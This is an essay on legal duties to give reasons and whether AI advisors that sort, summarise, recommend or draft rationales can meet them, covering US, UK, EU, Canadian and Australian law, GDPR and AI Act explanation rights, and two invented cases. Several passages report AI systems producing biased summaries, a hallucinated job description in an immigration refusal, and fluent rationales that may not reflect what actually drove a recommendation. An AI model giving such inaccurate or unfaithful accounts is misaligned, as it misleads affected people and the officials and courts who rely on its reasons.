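# Duties to Give Reasons in Administrative and Military Law, and Whether AI Advisors Can Help Meet Them

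## What it means to owe reasons, and what an AI advisor does

A duty to give reasons legally requires a decision-maker to state the grounds for a decision to someone entitled to know them. The recipient may be an applicant refused a benefit by a council, or a court reviewing a new regulation. In the armed forces, it may be a superior officer or an investigator examining an attack. Lawyers developed the duty for officials who read the file themselves or had staff read it for them.

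Many officials now use AI advisors, which are AI systems that sort, summarise, recommend or draft for a human who holds the legal power to decide. Benefit agencies, councils and armed forces all use software for some of this work. Systems built on language models can also write the rationale, meaning the text that serves as the grounds of a decision or recommendation, whoever or whatever wrote it. Whether such a text can satisfy a duty to give reasons depends partly on what the duty is for and partly on what "reason" means, which is ambiguous.

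### Causes, motives and grounds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason favours an action. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts. An explanatory reason explains the action, whether or not the person had it in mind.

The encyclopedia's example is a Chancellor (the British finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But she is corrupt, and she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Suppose we add that her husband has sold the company without telling her. Her false belief that he will benefit then explains why she introduced the tax. The expected reduction in obesity still justifies the tax, although it played no part in her thinking.

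In an official decision, the same three things are the grounds that justify the decision in law, the considerations that moved the official, and the causes of the output. Legal grounds are narrower than the philosophers' normative reasons, because even a sensible argument cannot justify a decision if the statute forbids the official to consider it. The causes of a computer model's output are the numbers inside the model, the text it received and the settings under which it ran. A complete account of these would seldom help the person affected. Similarly, a scan of a caseworker's brain would not help a claimant understand why the caseworker refused a claim, because it would not connect the facts of the claim to the rule. Causes still matter as evidence, because a ground of "medical need" looks doubtful if the applicant's postcode is found to have produced the recommendation.

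*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical disability scheme in which the grounds given for a decision are completely separate from what caused it. Software scores each claim by the words in it, and a claimant needs 100 points. Evidence that she can walk takes off 50 points, or 25 if the record adds that she needs a wheeled walker and manages only 300 feet. Machine learning then refines the rule against past cases, taking off 20 points in one group of claims and 30 in another, with further exceptions inside each group, until nobody can coherently explain a score. The agency might then turn to a chatbot tuned on old written decisions, which could write a convincing opinion for whatever result the score produced.

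Pasquale and Malgieri reject this arrangement. They argue that language models cannot apply law to facts because they merely predict the next word. This argument is weak, since how a system produces text does not settle how good the reasoning in the text is. They also object to explanations assembled after the score, and this objection is stronger. An excellent human lawyer asked to write up a score she had not seen computed would be in the same position as the chatbot. Her opinion might state grounds good enough to justify the result, but it would not explain how the agency reached it.

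### What reasons are for, and who reads them

In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2020) draws five benefits of public reason-giving from American legal scholarship: better decisions, more efficient government, constraint on the decision-maker, legitimacy and accountability.

Having to give reasons improves decisions because it tends to make officials deliberate longer, seek expert advice and imagine having to defend their choice. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write" because no reasons for the result they favoured would withstand public scrutiny. Giving reasons also improves efficiency, because the people who carry out a decision can act on its purpose. Deeks imagines a President who sends troops to Mali to persuade the population to reject radical Islam. Officers who know that purpose will choose different places and postures from officers who know only that they must fight.

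Giving a reason constrains later decisions because the reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a President declines to target a member of the armed group al-Shabaab on the ground that Congress has not authorised force against the group, officials will expect the same answer for the next member. Reasons also support legitimacy, which matters most for bodies with a weak electoral basis, such as courts. People who can read the reasons can criticise them, appeal, or ask a court to set the decision aside. Deeks also connects reasons with respect for the person who receives them, citing the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, who likens a decision without reasons to an order.

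If a model writes the reasons, some of these benefits may survive and others may not. A clear AI draft might help an applicant appeal more than two hurried lines from an overworked official would. The gain in deliberation is harder to preserve, because it comes from the work of composing the reasons, and an AI draft removes most of that work. Constraint is also doubtful, because a new rationale for every file commits the institution to nothing unless somebody compares it with the last one.

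Reasons have many kinds of readers, just as they have many purposes. For a new American regulation, Deeks lists the White House office that reviews rules, other agencies, Congress, the courts, the businesses and people whom the rule affects, and the general public. Some of these readers can overturn the decision, while others can only criticise it. When the decision is secret, as many national-security decisions are, the readers are mostly inside government, namely the officials who will carry it out and later administrations. Foreign allies sometimes receive reasons too, and the writer may have in mind a "notional public" that would judge the reasoning if it ever came out. Deeks argues that secret reasons still improve and restrain decisions, though less than public ones, and she defends them only as better than no reasons. Much of targeting is secret in this way. The people most at risk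 from an attack do not see the rationale beforehand, so any correction has to come from a reader on the attacker's side.

### Four jobs for an AI advisor

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) attributes six functions to military decision-support systems, from taking in data to automating the orders that carry out a decision. Four jobs matter most for giving reasons, in both civil and military work: sorting cases, summarising a file, recommending an outcome and drafting the reasons. A single product may do all four.

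The US Social Security Administration uses simple software to sort disability claims, as Pasquale and Malgieri explain. The software looks for the names of certain grave diseases in one field of the application and sends those claims to a faster queue. Of 1,041,383 applicants in one year's group, 36 per cent succeeded at first and 59 per cent in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. Nobody loses a claim through the sorting itself, but an applicant who misspells her disease too badly for the software to match may wait longer and never learn why.

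Summaries carry a less visible risk. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), led by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, used the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. The researchers swapped the person's gender in a copy of each record and had language models summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries according to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and more often omitted or softened similar needs in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure, according to the study's preprint. Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The mechanism still matters because an official who read only the Gemma summary could honestly state the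 considerations that moved her, even though they would have depended on the client's sex.

Councils already face a version of this problem with AI tools that transcribe and write up social workers' conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. Many said the tools saved time, but Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the interviewees differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the institute's researchers warning that errors in care records could affect decisions about people.

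The best-known military AI systems make recommendations. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces, combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and communications into one picture. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and obtain a proposed course of action, including the munitions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report a large saving in staff, with 20 people in one Army corps doing targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

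In a smaller trial in May 2025, the US Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade gave a language model called CamoGPT its priority targets, ammunition forecasts and manoeuvre plans during a five-day training cycle. Maxwell, Roger and Davis report in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* that the model produced several coherent plans in under five minutes, with ranked targets and a logic for the order of fire. It also exposed gaps in surveillance that a staff short of time might have missed. But it could not analyse terrain, handled poorly structured inputs badly, and lacked the judgement to interpret the commander's intent. The three are Army officers writing about their own service's trial, and they favour wider use, so the failures they report are more credible than the successes.

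A recommendation counts as advice only if the human can depart from it. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool places older people at one of eight levels of funded home support. Internal papers of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describe the level as the decision of a human delegate, who must follow the method in the rules. Yet assessors could not override the tool's result, and The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that senators questioned this restriction at an inquiry. The same outlet's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department later added a way to reopen and amend the assessment, which critics called a workaround. According to HelloCare (2025), the department insists that the tool is a rule-based process and not AI.

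The same dispute has arisen over Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS. In *a new way of planning*, the agency promises that trained staff will always approve plans, while Guardian Australia reported from an internal briefing that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Both statements can be true, since a person may have to approve a plan without any power to change it. A useful test is Barrett's question in *AI in the NDIS*, "Can a human being change the number?" If the answer is no, the system is making the decision, even if a staff member formally approves the plan.

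Drafting the reasons bears most directly on the duty to give them. In civil administration, a model can turn an application into a complete decision letter, with facts, rule and conclusion, for an official to check. The evidence from the war in Iran is weaker because it comes through press reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays the Guardian's account that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also says only that the Pentagon is reportedly using the system for legal evaluation. Neither account establishes whether a lawyer received a written rationale or only a mark on a screen.

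### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "she walks with a", for instance, it might give "frame" 60 per cent and "stick" 25 per cent. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token, which is one reason two runs on the same file can produce different letters. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, first using large collections of text and then using examples and ratings of good answers.

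Many models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can change the answer. But the model generates the chain in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the chain will mention everything that influenced the answer. An explanation written after the recommendation cannot have produced it, though it may still correctly describe what did.

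### Two invented cases

In Case A, a council pays for 40 hours of home care a week for a disabled woman who lives alone. At her yearly review, a language model reads her file, which contains care workers' notes, an occupational therapist's assessment and the council's earlier decisions. It recommends 25 hours and drafts the letter to her. The only reason the draft gives is that her mobility has improved and she can now wash and prepare meals without help. A council officer has the legal power to decide and may change the number of hours or discard the draft.

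The figure of 25 might come from a care worker's note about one good week, or from a pattern in the council's earlier decisions. The officer might make the cut because of the therapist's assessment, the fluency of the draft or pressure on the budget. Justification for the cut is a separate matter and depends on the woman's needs and on how the law requires the council to assess them.

In Case B, a model combines drone images, intercepted calls and vehicle tracks, and nominates a warehouse for attack as a weapons store. A working clinic stands 60 metres away. The model also drafts the rationale: lorries come only at night, men unload long crates, and a caller has mentioned a delivery at that address. A commander with authority to approve the attack receives both. Nobody is firing from the warehouse, and the commander has some hours to decide.

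The woman in Case A will receive her letter, and she knows better than anyone whether she can cook a meal. Nobody will send the rationale in Case B to the clinic, so if the crates hold medical supplies, the commander or someone on the staff has to think of that before the attack.

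## When officials must state reasons, and how much they must say

The woman in Case A has a right to an explanation only if a legal rule gives her one. Courts in Britain, Canada and Australia have never accepted that officials must explain every decision. They look first for a duty in the statute that governs the decision, and in Britain and Canada they may add one where fairness requires it. The European Union imposes a general duty to give reasons on its own institutions. American federal law sets different duties for different kinds of decision.

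| Who decides | Source of the duty | What the official must state |
|---|---|---|
| US agency making a regulation | Administrative Procedure Act, section 553(c) | A "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose |
| US agency refusing an application | Same Act, section 555(e) | Brief grounds, unless the refusal is self-explanatory or confirms an earlier one |
| US agency deciding after a formal hearing | Same Act, section 557(c) | Findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion |
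| UK public body | The governing statute, or common-law fairness | Whatever the statute specifies; otherwise enough to show why it decided as it did |
| EU institution | Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU; Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights | The reasons on which the act rests |
| Canadian public body | The governing statute, or procedural fairness | A justification that a court can follow from evidence to result |
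| Australian federal official | Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, section 13, on written request | Findings on material facts, the evidence for them, and the reasons |

### The United States

The US Supreme Court has built a demanding test on modest statutory wording. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and the leading case on this standard is *State Farm* (1983). The road-safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Court overturned that decision because the regulator had ignored an alternative to scrapping the rule and had relied on a factual finding that the evidence contradicted.

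The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a view too implausible to be a product of expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) adds that courts require actual evidence and will not accept a "conclusory statement". Courts usually send back or strike down a decision that the agency has explained badly. In *Ohio v EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one significant public comment.

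This test has critics and may not last in its present form. According to Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, the text of the Act gives it little support. In 1935, in its last case on the phrase "arbitrary and capricious" before Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court upheld a decision merely because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. A Court committed to reading statutes literally could return to a similar standard. Pierce hopes it will not, because he thinks the duty stops each new president from reversing the last one's policies without reasons or evidence. The Court was still applying the duty in 2025.

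Section 555(e) requires an agency to give a reason when it refuses an individual request, but the agency can explain much less than it must for a regulation. In *Tourus Records v DEA* (2001), the agency's letter told a company only that it had not adequately supported its claim of poverty. A federal appeals court held that the letter gave a conclusion without explaining it. The agency still won because internal memoranda written at the time contained its reasoning.

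The Act binds federal agencies only, and it exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime, so the commander in Case B has no duties under it. An American version of Case A would probably also fall outside the Act, because the states run Medicaid, the public health programme that pays for most home care. She would rely instead on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that an official who ends someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full legal opinion. In later cases, courts have adjusted the procedure by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Federal Medicaid rules also require a clear statement of the specific reasons.

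### Britain and the European Union

British judges require officials to give reasons where a person could not otherwise find out whether something had gone wrong with a decision. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum terms that prisoners serving life for murder must spend in custody. A prisoner who knew only his crime and the number of years could hardly detect an unlawful decision. The House of Lords, then the highest court, therefore held that fairness entitled him to the reasons.

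The UK Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a whole community in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A council committee had approved more than 500 homes in a protected landscape, although its planning officers had advised a smaller scheme. Environmental regulations already required a statement of the main reasons, but the Court added that the common law would have required one too. The proposal was controversial and departed from important policies, and nobody could infer the committee's reasons from an officers' report that it had rejected. When a committee accepts its officers' advice, their report will normally supply the reasons.

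Fairness can also require officials to give people information before deciding. Writing as a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2024) says in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that judges should insist that people invited to comment learn the "gist" of what counts against them, including where software is involved. In Case A, the officer would have to tell the woman about the care worker's note before settling on 25 hours. She could then explain that the note described one unusually good week, which even a flawless letter sent after the decision would not let her do in time.

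In the EU, Articles 296 and 41 apply to the Union's own institutions, so a city council in Vienna or Rotterdam owes reasons under national law, though the results are similar. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and contributors from nine other legal systems apply their own law to an invented applicant, Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest" without further explanation. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law, thinks the refusal plainly lacks adequate reasons. Zußner reaches the same view for Austria, adding that Ms Tramp does not need the program's source code because the authority owes her a clear understanding of the factors behind the refusal.

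Wang's contribution on China describes a case in which the reasons given were true but too general. A housing bureau had refused a licence to sell bottled gas, stressing repeatedly that the gas is flammable, explosive and toxic. In 2021 the Zhejiang provincial high court ruled against the bureau because the bureau had produced no evidence that this applicant failed to meet the licensing conditions.

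### Canada and Australia

Canada's duty to give reasons dates from *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four children born in Canada, had asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and the immigration department refused without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that fairness requires a written explanation when a decision matters this much to someone's life. It then accepted a junior officer's notes as the explanation, so even informal reasons can be adequate.

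Australia, by contrast, has no general common-law duty to give reasons. In *Osmond* (1986), a public servant had lost an appeal over a promotion and wanted to know why. The state's appeal court held that fairness entitled him to reasons, but the High Court reversed that decision and left any general duty to parliaments. The federal parliament had already given people affected by many federal decisions a right to request a statement of reasons, under the 1977 Act shown in the table. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 gives a similar right for decisions that the tribunal can review. People who don't request reasons may therefore never receive them, even when they are entitled to them.

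### How much is enough

Reasons are adequate if they say enough for the reader to understand and contest the decision. The best-known British statement of this standard is in *South Buckinghamshire District Council v Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy woman in serious ill health, lived without planning permission on her own land in the Green Belt, where policy allowed such development only in "very special circumstances". A planning inspector let her stay because she had nowhere else to go and a move would disrupt her medical treatment. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis, but the House of Lords thought the inspector had written enough. Lord Brown observed that others might have decided differently, but "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

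His summary of the law is now the usual starting point. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand why the decision-maker reached the result and what he or she concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not mention every consideration, and judges read them as addressed to people who already know the dispute. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood the law or the policy, or failed to decide rationally on relevant grounds. Even if the reasons are inadequate, the challenger must show that the inadequacy caused her real prejudice.

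The council in *Dover* failed this test on points its own experts had raised. The officers had advised that landscaping would be "largely ineffective" at hiding the buildings, but the committee relied on the screening being effective and did not explain why it disagreed. It also did not explain why it rejected expert advice that a smaller scheme could still be financially viable. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court upheld that order.

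In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada put more weight on answering the affected person's arguments. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who later turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of a foreign government's employees or representatives. Her reasons did not properly address his argument that the exception covered only families with diplomatic privileges, and the Court held her decision unreasonable. Officials need not answer every point, but they must deal meaningfully with the central ones, and failing to do so may suggest that they never took them in. It is rarely enough to recite the statute, summarise the submissions and announce a result.

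The two courts differ on whether important decisions need fuller reasons. In Canada they do, and the harsher the consequences, the more carefully the official must justify them. Under *Porter* the standard stays the same whatever the stakes, and the detail required depends on the issues in dispute. The difference may be small in Case A, because cutting someone's care by more than a third is serious and is also likely to produce a dispute about what she can do for herself.

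Courts give officials more latitude in routine decisions. Canadian visa officers process very many applications, and the Federal Court of Canada does not expect perfection from them. It tolerates boilerplate if the conclusion follows from the premises and the wording gives no reason to doubt that the officer considered the facts.

The Federal Court of Canada's *Mirrajaby v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025) illustrates the minimum an official must say. Ziba Mirrajaby, an Iranian, wanted to bring her son on a two-week visit to her husband, who was working in Canada. A visa officer refused them both in identical words, finding that their "assets and financial situation are insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". They had supplied detailed financial information. Justice Norris did not object to template sentences in themselves, but the officer had not explained why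 the money was too little for a two-week visit. He called the finding "incomprehensible" and set both refusals aside. He did not demand a long answer, and a sentence comparing their savings with the likely cost of the trip might have been enough.

### Two drafts for Case A

Suppose the woman told the council at her review that she can wash and cook on good days only, and that on bad days she cannot stand for more than a few minutes. The AI advisor might produce this:

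> We have carried out a thorough, person-centred review and have carefully considered all the information available to us, including your own views. Your mobility has improved and you can now wash and prepare meals without help. We have therefore decided that 25 hours a week will meet your needs in a proportionate way while continuing to promote your independence and wellbeing.

With a different prompt, or a better model, it might produce this:

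> Your 40 hours a week included 21 for washing, dressing and meals. On 12 May the occupational therapist watched you wash, dress and cook a hot meal without help. You told us that you can do this only on good days, and we accept that. Your care workers recorded 9 days in the past 12 weeks on which you needed help with these tasks. We are replacing the 21 hours with 6, enough for two bad days a week at 3 hours a day. The other 19 hours, for shopping, laundry, going out and getting to bed, stay the same.

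*State Farm* requires a link between facts and choice, which is a useful check on any decision whose result is a number, although the case would not govern a council's letter.

| Test | Generic draft | Specific draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can she understand why her hours fell? (*Porter*) | In part: she learns that the council thinks she has improved | Yes, task by task |
| Does it resolve the main disputed issue? (*Porter*) | No: it leaves out good and bad days | Yes: it accepts that her condition varies and counts the bad days |
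| Does it answer her central argument? (*Vavilov*) | No: it mentions "your own views" without stating them | Yes |
| Does it connect the facts to the choice? (*State Farm*) | No: the same facts would fit 20 hours or 30 | Yes: 21 hours become 6, with the arithmetic shown |

The generic draft fails because it does not address the specific objection she raised, which is much the same reason the visa refusals in *Mirrajaby* failed. In the council's favour, judges read a decision letter as addressed to someone who knows the background, and this one does identify the improvement the council relied on. If she had agreed at the review that she could now manage alone, and had questioned nothing else, a short letter might have been enough once it explained the figure of 25.

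The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *Savva* (2010), which concerned a disabled woman's care budget in London. It held that a council must explain how it arrived at the sum. A list of the services she needed, with the assumed time for each and the hourly cost, would be enough. The specific draft comes close to that, and most of its extra length is numbers.

Those numbers also give her something to dispute. She might reply that her bad days come in runs of five, that no care agency will send somebody at an hour's notice, or that the therapist visited on a good day. With the generic draft, she has to guess what to disprove.

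### Whether a good draft shows that anyone considered the case

By the tests so far, the specific paragraph is adequate even if a language model wrote every word of it. The law gives this conclusion good support. In *Dover* the Supreme Court said that the duty's requirements should not in principle depend on the procedure by which an authority reaches its decision. Canadian judges have reasoned similarly about software. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews challenges to Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that helps visa officers organise files and prepare reasons. The immigration department says the tool contains no AI. In *Haghshenas* (2023) an applicant argued that AI had helped to refuse him a work permit. The judge found that an officer had made the decision and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether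 AI was involved.

The practical argument is that officers use templates largely because they lack time, and a model can answer each of an applicant's points in seconds. If every refused visitor received a paragraph about her own bank statements, many of the failures in the Canadian cases would disappear.

But courts also use the text as evidence of what the official considered and understood. Under *Porter*, a serious gap in the reasons supports an inference that the decision-maker misunderstood something. Under *Vavilov*, silence on a central argument raises doubt about whether the official noticed it. These inferences work because, until recently, an official who wrote a specific answer to an argument had usually read it. With a language model, the council officer could send the specific draft without opening the file, and the letter would look the same as if she had spent a morning on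 it.

Lord Bridge, in a planning case that *Porter* follows, worried that excessive legalism would test officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". Courts might then overturn sound decisions because the reasons were clumsily written. AI drafting creates the opposite risk, that careless decisions will survive because the reasons are well written.

Clumsy writing has often exposed bad decisions. In *Mirrajaby*, the mother and son received identical reasons, a strong sign that nobody had looked closely at either application. An AI model would have written a different paragraph for each. In *Baker*, the officer's notes dwelt on Baker's mental illness, reliance on welfare and number of children in such hostile terms that the Supreme Court found a reasonable apprehension of bias. An AI advisor asked to turn those notes into a professional letter would very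 likely have removed the hostile tone without changing the decision.

Specific details in a decision are less reassuring than they used to be, because they may not be true of the person it concerns. Powell (2026), answering a reader's question in the *Jamaica Gleaner*, describes the case of Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University whom Canada refused permanent residence in February 2026 over a mismatch in her job duties. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes a Toronto Star report in which her lawyer said the software had "hallucinated" her job description. The department stated in a disclaimer that an officer had verified all the generated content. Dr Adé could spot the problem because she knew her own job, but a judge with only the letter would have seen reasons that looked specific to her.

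An AI draft can be adequate despite this objection, but an adequate letter is now weaker evidence that an official considered the case, so a court has to look beyond the letter more often. Judges can still compare the reasons with the file. In *Mehrara* (2024), another Chinook case that Karas and Asadi discuss, an officer doubted that a study plan made sense for the applicant's career, although the applicant had explained in detail how it fitted her education, work and business plans. The court set the refusal aside without deciding what part the software had played. Such a comparison can show that a draft ignores important evidence, but not whether the official read any of the evidence the draft discusses.

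To prove that second kind of failure, an applicant needs to know how the official and the software produced the decision. In *Raja* (2023) the court dismissed a complaint about Chinook because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss anything. Such evidence is hard to get if the department does not keep it. The judge in *Mehrara* could decide the case without the material Chinook had generated, because the reasons did not match the evidence, but he cautioned that systematically deleting that material may not be best practice.

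## Rights to have an automated decision explained

A right to an explanation of an automated process could supply the evidence that the applicant in *Raja* lacked. This right concerns how the software works and what part it played in the decision, whereas a duty to give reasons concerns why the outcome is lawful.

A council could satisfy either duty while breaching the other. The specific letter in Case A explains, task by task, why the woman's hours fell to 25, and it never mentions a model. Suppose the council wrote instead that a language model had read her file, that the care workers' notes had influenced the model's figure most, and that an officer had accepted the figure. She would know how the council arrived at 25 hours, but not why 25 hours are enough for someone who cannot stand for long on her bad days.

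*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses a credit-scoring example to argue that the law should prioritize justifying decisions over explaining software. That priority is right for the woman's care, but an explanation is still useful to her. If she learns that a single note drove the figure, she knows which document to dispute.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

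The best-known right of this kind is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

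Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human approval were enough to exempt a decision, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone click a button.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made avoidance harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores that lawyers call *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whether to lend.

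The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If SCHUFA had been right that it had not made the decision, it would have owed OQ no explanation of her score, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

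The ruling depends on how much the score affected the outcome, and the Court did not ask whether anyone at the bank had thought about the application. That should help people whose cases are decided by an official who always agrees with the software. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a council running its own model, since the Court was partly concerned with the gap that arises when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. Even so, European data-protection regulators do not accept a token human check. Their guidelines require the person checking to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

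### What the organisation must explain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

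An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU set a different standard, under which CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used, and the complexity of the system was no excuse for withholding it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different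 data would have changed the result.

In Case A, an explanation of that kind might state that the model would have recommended 36 hours if the file had not included the care worker's note about one good week, and 27 if it had not included the therapist's assessment. Someone would have to rerun the model with each document removed to get these figures. Asking the model why it recommended 25 would be much easier, but its answer, however fluent, may not describe the principles *actually* applied, as the Court requires.

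The Court also held that an organisation claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that a country cannot fix the result in advance. The procedure works well for a credit agency that knows its own formula, but a council that rents a language model from a supplier may be able to hand over only its instructions to the model and whatever outputs it kept.

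### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves out many decisions in which software advises and a human decides. Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines whether the ordinary duty to give reasons can cover such decisions when EU bodies use AI to inform them. Fink and Finck conclude that this duty, which Article 41 of the Charter imposes on EU bodies, is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear. In their view, neither the data-protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. One practical uncertainty is whether a statement of reasons must mention the software, since the Treaty and the Charter require reasons but do not specify how an institution must account for its tools.

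The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation. As AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm. The final Act includes one, so Fink and Finck's criticism of the draft no longer fully applies.

The text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation comes from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. Three conditions apply:

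- The deployer decided on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, education and border control. It also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, a use that closely matches Case A.

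Article 86 can apply where an official made a real decision with the help of software, because it does not contain the word "solely". AlgoSoc gives the example of fraud-detection software that selects people for officials to investigate, a case that would usually fall outside the GDPR right.

Article 86 excludes the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III, and EU or national law can restrict the right further. The right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it, so a person who can get a full explanation under the GDPR must use the GDPR. The Act as a whole does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the clinic's staff in Case B could not rely on it.

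A less obvious exception is in Article 6(3), which removes some systems from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that perform only a preparatory task. AlgoSoc worries that operators will use it to exempt their own systems from the rules. A tool that only corrected the grammar of the officer's letter might qualify, but a model that reads a disabled woman's health records and proposes 25 hours of care should not.

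BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard should also govern Article 86, since both laws require something "meaningful" and aim to let people use their other rights. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, campaigned for the article. Its argument is convincing about how clear an explanation must be, but less so about what it must contain. Article 86 covers the system's "role" and the decision's "main elements", which sound narrower than the procedure and principles actually applied, the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because an officer could describe both without knowing why the model produced its figure.

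### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right in Article 86 would start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the main high-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, so Article 86 formally already applies.

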